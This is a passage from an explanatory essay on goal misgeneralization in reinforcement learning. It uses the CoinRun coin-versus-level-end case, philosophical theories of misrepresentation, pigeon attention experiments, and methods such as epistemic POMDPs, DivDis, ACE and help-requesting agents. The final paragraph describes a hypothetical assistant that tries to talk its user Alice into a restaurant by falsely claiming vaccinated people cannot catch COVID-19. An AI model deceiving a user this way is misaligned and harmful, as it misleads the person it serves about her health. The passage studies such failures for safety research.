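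Karen Neander, in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), reached the opposite conclusion about the frog. Its detector helps it get food, survive and reproduce by responding to small dark moving things. She argued that this response is the detector's own function because it is the detector's most specific contribution, and the rest depends on other organs and on the pond. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error, but a frog with a damaged detector would misrepresent if it snapped at something that wasn't small, dark and moving. The end-runner's detector likewise responds to open ground in the changed level exactly as it did in training. Nothing in the network is broken, so nothing has malfunctioned. There would be a malfunction if someone corrupted the weights and the agent stopped in the middle of a clear level.

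| Philosopher | What the frog's detector is for | Is the pellet an error? | Is running past the coin an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Not precise enough to say | No definite answer | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Finding food | Yes | Yes, if the code rewarded the coin |
| Neander | Finding small dark moving things | No | No |

The table extends the three positions to a case that none of the philosophers discussed, and each could object to details. For instance, a trained network may not divide into a part that produces signals and a part that uses them, as the frog divides into an eye and a stomach. Also, a frog that keeps eating pellets will starve, whereas the CoinRun agent loses nothing by scoring 0 in a test.

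None of the three makes the agent wrong before the coin moves. On Millikan's account, the end-runner's signal was true in every training level, because running right did lead to the coin. It became false when the experimenters moved the coin, although nothing about the agent had changed. People sometimes talk as if the agent was wrong all along, aiming for the end in every training level and getting the coin by luck. That would be a constant error that never showed. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty with errors of this type. If objects turned out to have no colours, for example, our experience of them would be wrong in the same way every time, and she thinks a theory of representation should allow for this.

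## Whether the agent has drawn a wrong conclusion from its training

Before the coin moved, the agent's training gave it no more reason to aim for the coin than for the end of the level. By the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, an observer who gives the coin goal a probability of $p$ before training, and the end goal $1-p$, still gives them the same probabilities afterwards. This counts against saying that the agent drew a wrong conclusion from its training when it settled on the end. If the end goal was an unreasonable guess, it was already unreasonable before training, so something was wrong with the prior.

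### Green, grue and the choice of a prior

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why one prediction seems better than another when the evidence fits both. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green.

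CoinRun has goals like this too. One is to touch the coin in every level built before training stops and to reach the end in every level built later. This goal fits the training record perfectly, but nobody would take it seriously. Goodman rejected the natural explanation that such alternatives are more complicated because they mention a date. Someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse case, would need a date to define "green", so which word looks complicated depends on the words one starts with. His answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have relied on it in many more past predictions.

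Entrenchment rules out the goal that includes a date, but it doesn't help us choose between the coin and the end of the level as the goal. People who play platform games have long used both concepts. The agent has no history of using either, since its network started from random weights and had made no predictions before training.

Simplicity might still help if it is measured by how few parameters a network needs to encode a goal. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, argues that training tends to find goals that need few parameters. Its example is a network with only three weights. The networks that pursue a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight and a line if it fixes two, and a search through the space of weights is more likely to reach a surface than a line. The post offers this as an intuition and proposes experiments to check it, such as retraining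 several hundred slightly altered copies of a network and studying the solutions.

Its CoinRun example is less convincing than the general idea. It compares "pick up the coin and go to the end" with "go to the end", and the first necessarily takes more to encode because it contains the second. The better comparison is with "touch the coin", which doesn't include going to the end. Still, the end goal is probably easier for this agent to act on. The agent sees only the area around its character, so the coin is out of view for much of a level, and a coin-seeker has to run right until it appears. A coin-seeking policy therefore needs a coin detector in addition to most of what an end-seeking policy does. A commenter on the post suggested looking at which habits a network learns first, and this also favors the end goal. Running right brings the first rewards, and once the agent does it reliably,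 a coin detector adds almost nothing in the training levels.

For a person, "touch the coin" is the simpler goal, because it is short, easy to check and needs no account of where a level ends. It is also short in the reward code, where it takes a single collision test. A learner that knew how people write games might reasonably favour the coin on these grounds, because rewards in games often depend on contact with an object, but the CoinRun agent had no such knowledge. What is simple for a network can explain why the agent learned to aim for the end of the level. It would justify that goal only if rewards tended to follow whatever is simple for networks, and there is no particular reason to think they do.

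### One pigeon and the other

In 1961 the psychologist George Reynolds gave two pigeons a problem of the same form (described in Vila and Monroy, 2015, *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*). For three minutes at a time, a key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking it brought food at irregular intervals. In the alternate periods, the key showed a white circle on green, and pecking it brought nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed the features separately, with the shapes on a black background and the colours without a shape. One pigeon pecked more at the triangle, and the other pecked more at red. Both pecked little at the circle or the green.

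Triangle and red had predicted food equally well, so neither bird had ignored any evidence. Reynolds didn't describe either of them as mistaken. He concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a display, where "attend" means that the aspect controls the bird's response. In a second experiment, he added a lamp beside the key to show which aspect would be rewarded, a signal that CoinRun lacks. Pecking at the triangle produced food when the lamp was green, and pecking at red produced food when it was yellow.

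Two birds are a small sample, and later results differ. Vila and Monroy report that researchers who repeated the experiment in 1970 found that colour usually gained more control than shape. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, used the same two displays and found something similar. They also measured how quickly their birds later learned to respond to each feature on its own, and by this measure both features had gained some control. A bird that never pecks at the triangle may therefore still have learned about it, so a test of what an animal does can miss part of what it has learned.

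In Vila and Monroy's version for people, four students had 30 seconds to escape from a collapsing Mayan temple on a computer screen by clicking on a hidden spot, which was always in the right angle of a triangle and next to a purple symbol. When the researchers tested the triangle and the symbols separately, all four students relied more on the symbol. In a second experiment, which varied the symbols' colour, the triangle's shape had more influence. As with the mouse that received extra copies of the dish grid, changing how the cues looked changed which one the learner used.

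*Multiple feature use in pigeons' category discrimination* lists Reynolds's study among many older ones in which several features predict food perfectly. The tie is less obvious in *Focused and distributed*, where Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the right category. Of the other four, three matched that category and one matched the other, so a bird that went by the majority of those four would also have been right every time. In an earlier study with seven features, the group had found that pigeons spread their attention over several and did not rely strongly on the single perfect one, which would leave them less affected if one cue later stopped predicting the category.

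### A wrong guess and too much confidence

Someone who has to choose between two equally likely goals is not being unreasonable if they choose the wrong one. But it is a mistake to act as if the other goal had no chance of being right, even if the guess turns out to be correct.

In the changed level of the five-cell corridor, the coin is on the ledge above cell 2. Suppose first that episodes last only six steps, too few for an agent to run to cell 4 and come back for the coin. If touching the coin also ends the episode, the agent has to choose between the coin and the end of the corridor. Ignoring discounting, going for the coin earns 1 if the coin goal is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is $p$, the probability that the coin goal is right. Running to the end has an expected return of $1-p$. An agent with $p=0.4$ should therefore run to the end, and it will be wrong 40 percent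 of the time even though it has made no mistake in its reasoning.

If touching the coin doesn't end the episode, the agent can do both. Suppose that the ledge has a railing on its right side, so the agent has to climb back down to cell 2 before it goes on. It touches the coin on its third step, is back on cell 2 on its fourth and reaches cell 4 on its sixth, instead of its fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward is worth 0.81 on the third step, 0.729 on the fourth and about 0.590 on the sixth. The detour is better when

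$$0.81\,p+0.590\,(1-p)>0.729\,(1-p).$$

Subtracting $0.590\,(1-p)$ from both sides leaves $0.81\,p>0.139\,(1-p)$, which holds when $p$ is greater than about 0.15. So an agent that is 80 percent sure of the end goal should still go up for the coin. Without the railing, the agent would reach cell 4 on its fifth step, and the threshold would fall to about 0.08.

Under the original rules, with ten steps and an episode that ends at the coin, the agent gives up even less reward by acting on its doubt. It can run to cell 4 first and then turn back for the coin, as the cautious agent did under inverse reward design. This loses no reward if the end goal is right, so it is better than staying put for every $p$ above zero.

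Real CoinRun episodes can last 1,000 steps, so the agent often has time to turn back, though a wall too high to climb from the other side could stop it. But *CoinRun* shows the standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in view behind it. It acts as an agent with $p=0$ would, and nothing in its training supports that much certainty.

This criticism of the behaviour is fair, but it is less clear that the agent is certain of anything. Its network assigns probabilities to actions but not separately to goals. Also, every time the character reached the wall during training, it got the coin and the episode ended, so the agent never had to choose what to do after arriving without a reward.

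### Uncertainty as part of the problem

A different kind of training could make it useful for an agent to doubt its conclusions. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, treat an agent's uncertainty about new levels as part of the problem it has to solve. They begin with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows until it sees otters, which works 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so an ordinary algorithm teaches it to use maps. But it may misread the map in a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was the worse choice in every training zoo.

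The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know exactly how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as hiding the otters' location. They therefore model the situation as a *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that determines what will happen and what reward it will get. They call their version the *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about its environment.

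It works as follows. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments, including their rewards, and updates it on the training record $D$. At the start of each episode, an environment $M$ is drawn at random from the updated beliefs. The agent acts in $M$ until the episode ends, without seeing which environment it is in. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $M$, its expected return in the epistemic POMDP is

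$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid D\big].$$

Two environments are enough for the corridor. They have the same cells and ledge, but one gives reward for touching the coin and the other for reaching cell 4. An episode in the changed level uses the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. The calculations about the detour were solutions to small epistemic POMDPs, and an agent trained this way would learn to go to both places whenever that was worth the extra steps.

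Ghosh and colleagues prove that the expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals the expected return in testing if the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior. This condition gives one clear sense in which a prior can be better or worse. If designers whose training levels all look like the original CoinRun reward the coin in nine cases out of ten, then 0.9 is the right value for $p$. One could in principle estimate that figure from a record of many games, but not from a single game in which the coin never moves.

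The same work includes a close parallel to the agent that waits at the wall. Ghosh and colleagues trained agents to name the item of clothing in a picture. A right answer ends the episode, and a wrong one gives a reward of -1 and another guess at the same picture. An agent trained with a standard algorithm always gave the same answer to a given picture, so when its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated the guess until time ran out. Two simple variants, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked down its list of likely answers, did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

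Each failed guess in this game is evidence, and an agent needs memory to use it fully. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. If it gives one label a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so it should choose the first label two-thirds of the time. It will average 0.8 mistakes per picture, while an agent that remembers a mistake and switches will average 0.2. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to every decision is no substitute, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is.

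The CoinRun agent gets similar evidence when it reaches the wall and the episode continues. In training, the episode ended almost as soon as the agent reached the wall. An agent that considered several goals possible could take the continuing episode as a sign that it hadn't yet done what earned reward, and go back for the coin.

Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. They trained on 200 levels in each of four games from the same collection as CoinRun, but did not include CoinRun itself. In three of the games LEEP earned clearly more reward on new levels than a standard algorithm, and in the fourth it did about as well. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, the standard agent ended up worse than an untrained one, and LEEP avoided this. LEEP would probably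 not help with the coin, because the coin is at the end of every original CoinRun level, so all four policies could learn to run to the end whichever levels they were trained on.

### Keeping several goals open

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that deliberately produces classifiers that disagree. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels after seeing only cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would be right on every training picture. Training many networks separately may not produce both classifiers, because each network is likely to pick the easier feature.

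DivDis therefore trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to classify the training pictures correctly. At the same time, the heads have to make statistically independent predictions on a set of new, unlabelled pictures, where some cows might stand on sand. The method measures dependence between the predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ of two heads by their mutual information,

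$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

which is zero when knowing one prediction gives no information about the other. Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement for a good reason. A head that always contradicted another one on the new pictures would disagree as much as possible while using exactly the same feature. Its mutual information with that head would be high, so the method would penalize it.

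In the second stage, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. When the easy feature and the label matched perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new data did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 such labels. In some experiments, a single label was enough. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at maps of the image regions each head relies on.

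Two hypotheses and one answer would also be enough to determine whether the goal in CoinRun is the coin or the end of the level, but the method needs unlabelled images in which the coin is somewhere else. The two always appear together in the original levels, so the heads could not learn to make independent predictions from those alone. Someone would have to supply the extra images, though without labelling them with rewards.

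The company Aligned AI did this in 2023 with its ACE algorithm. After ordinary training with the coin at the end, the ACE agent explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. From these the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which matched the end goal and the coin goal. One version of the agent, which the company calls prudent, then tried to maximize the average of the two, which is the same as setting $p$ to one half. For another version, a person looked at two images, one typical of each candidate, and chose the one that showed success. This second version then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

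The company reports that in 50,000 new *CoinRun* levels, the standard agent got the coin 59.13 percent of the time, the prudent agent 65.42 percent, and the agent with the human's answer 71.70 percent. ACE also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall.

These are improvements, but the better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The company gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so we can't tell how many misses came from uncertainty about the goal and how many from lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at exactly the right two candidates. The human's answer supplies the single bit of information that the original levels lack.

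Shah and colleagues discuss keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to a person whenever those functions give different answers. They see two difficulties besides the amount of computation required. If the agent acts only when all the functions give the same answer, it may hardly act at all, because some odd function will nearly always give a different one. Inverse reward design, which guards against the least favourable candidate, has this problem. If the agent averages over the functions instead, its behaviour depends heavily on the prior, as happens with the prudent ACE agent. Minimax regret avoids choosing a prior over levels, but it relies on a reward function that already covers the new levels.

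### When the agent asks for help

An agent that can ask for help doesn't need to know the right goal in advance, but it does need to notice when the goal is unclear. CHAI tested whether a CoinRun agent would notice. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent into 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

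The first set of methods made the agent ask when it was unsure how to act, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from its training levels. The researchers tried five such measures. All of them raised the agent's score, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin.

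CHAI regards this as too late, and in many settings it would be. In CoinRun it may still be useful, since the mentor can sometimes lead the character back. It also fits the idea that the agent's training didn't cover reaching the wall and finding no coin. The agent becomes less confident in its actions there, but that isn't the same as suspecting that it has the wrong goal.

The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. The second version worked better than the measures of action uncertainty. However, asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the measures of action uncertainty. Random questions probably helped because some came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

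To find out how good a strategy could be, CHAI also used the levels with moved coins to train two programs that decide when the mentor should take over. This training requires rewards from the new levels, which wouldn't be available in normal use. The program given the raw image called on the mentor 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was on the screen and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation called on the mentor 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent. It had learned to call on the mentor near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both programs did far better than any of the realistic methods.

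CHAI infers that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, and the inference doesn't quite fit the slight sensitivity to coins that Langosco and colleagues measured in their own agent, though a faint trace of the coin might be too weak for the second program to use. If CHAI is right, the charge of overconfidence changes, because the agent had no means of representing the coin goal and so couldn't have dismissed it too quickly. Its network had discarded the feature that distinguished the two goals. Wilkie and Masson's pigeons seem to have retained more of what they saw.

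A better coin detector would have let the agent detect that a coin was in an unusual place, but the agent would still have needed the mentor to determine whether that mattered. The mentor could do this because it had trained on levels where the coin alone brought reward.

### When the evidence was there

Some agents pursue the wrong goal despite having had evidence against it. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent got no reward for the first shield it picked up, which was enough to rule out a reward function that rewards picking up shields.

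The agent that trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, which suggests, but does not establish, that it drew a conclusion its own rewards contradicted. It collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists other goals that might have served about as well in training, such as collecting exactly five shields, one for each monster, and then turning to apples. The rewards ruled out shields as a source of reward, but they left open what the agent should do without monsters, because it had hardly ever been in a world without them. An agent that trained on episodes of 100 steps did experience such a world, and it behaved almost exactly like one that trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

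An observer who read the training record could not reasonably have believed that shields were valuable. But the training algorithm never formed a belief about the reward function, and it did little to correct a habit that didn't reduce reward while monsters were around. The agent's fault is therefore a habit that fits badly with evidence it had received. This is worse than the CoinRun agent's position, but not as bad as ignoring an argument it had understood.

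The agent that followed a partner through coloured spheres comes closer to that. When the partner led it to the wrong spheres, the agent observed the penalties but kept following. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 that its partner was reliable. Suppose also that a visit brings a penalty one time in 100 with a reliable partner and half of the time with an unreliable one. Each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is unreliable by 50. After two penalties, the chance that the partner is reliable drops from 99 percent to about 4 percent, and a sensible agent would look for the right order by itself.

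This agent also had the memory it would have needed. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to continue in the order it had been shown. If it could remember that order, it could presumably have remembered a few penalties. But it lacked experience of partners who were wrong. The researchers who first trained it have suggested using a wider range of partners, so that it would learn to choose whom to follow.

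Even perfect use of the evidence wouldn't prevent every case. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets friends in restaurants, so it learns to book restaurants. During the pandemic Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant, falsely assuring her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It has correctly concluded that she would rather stay at home, so more evidence about her wishes wouldn't change what it books.
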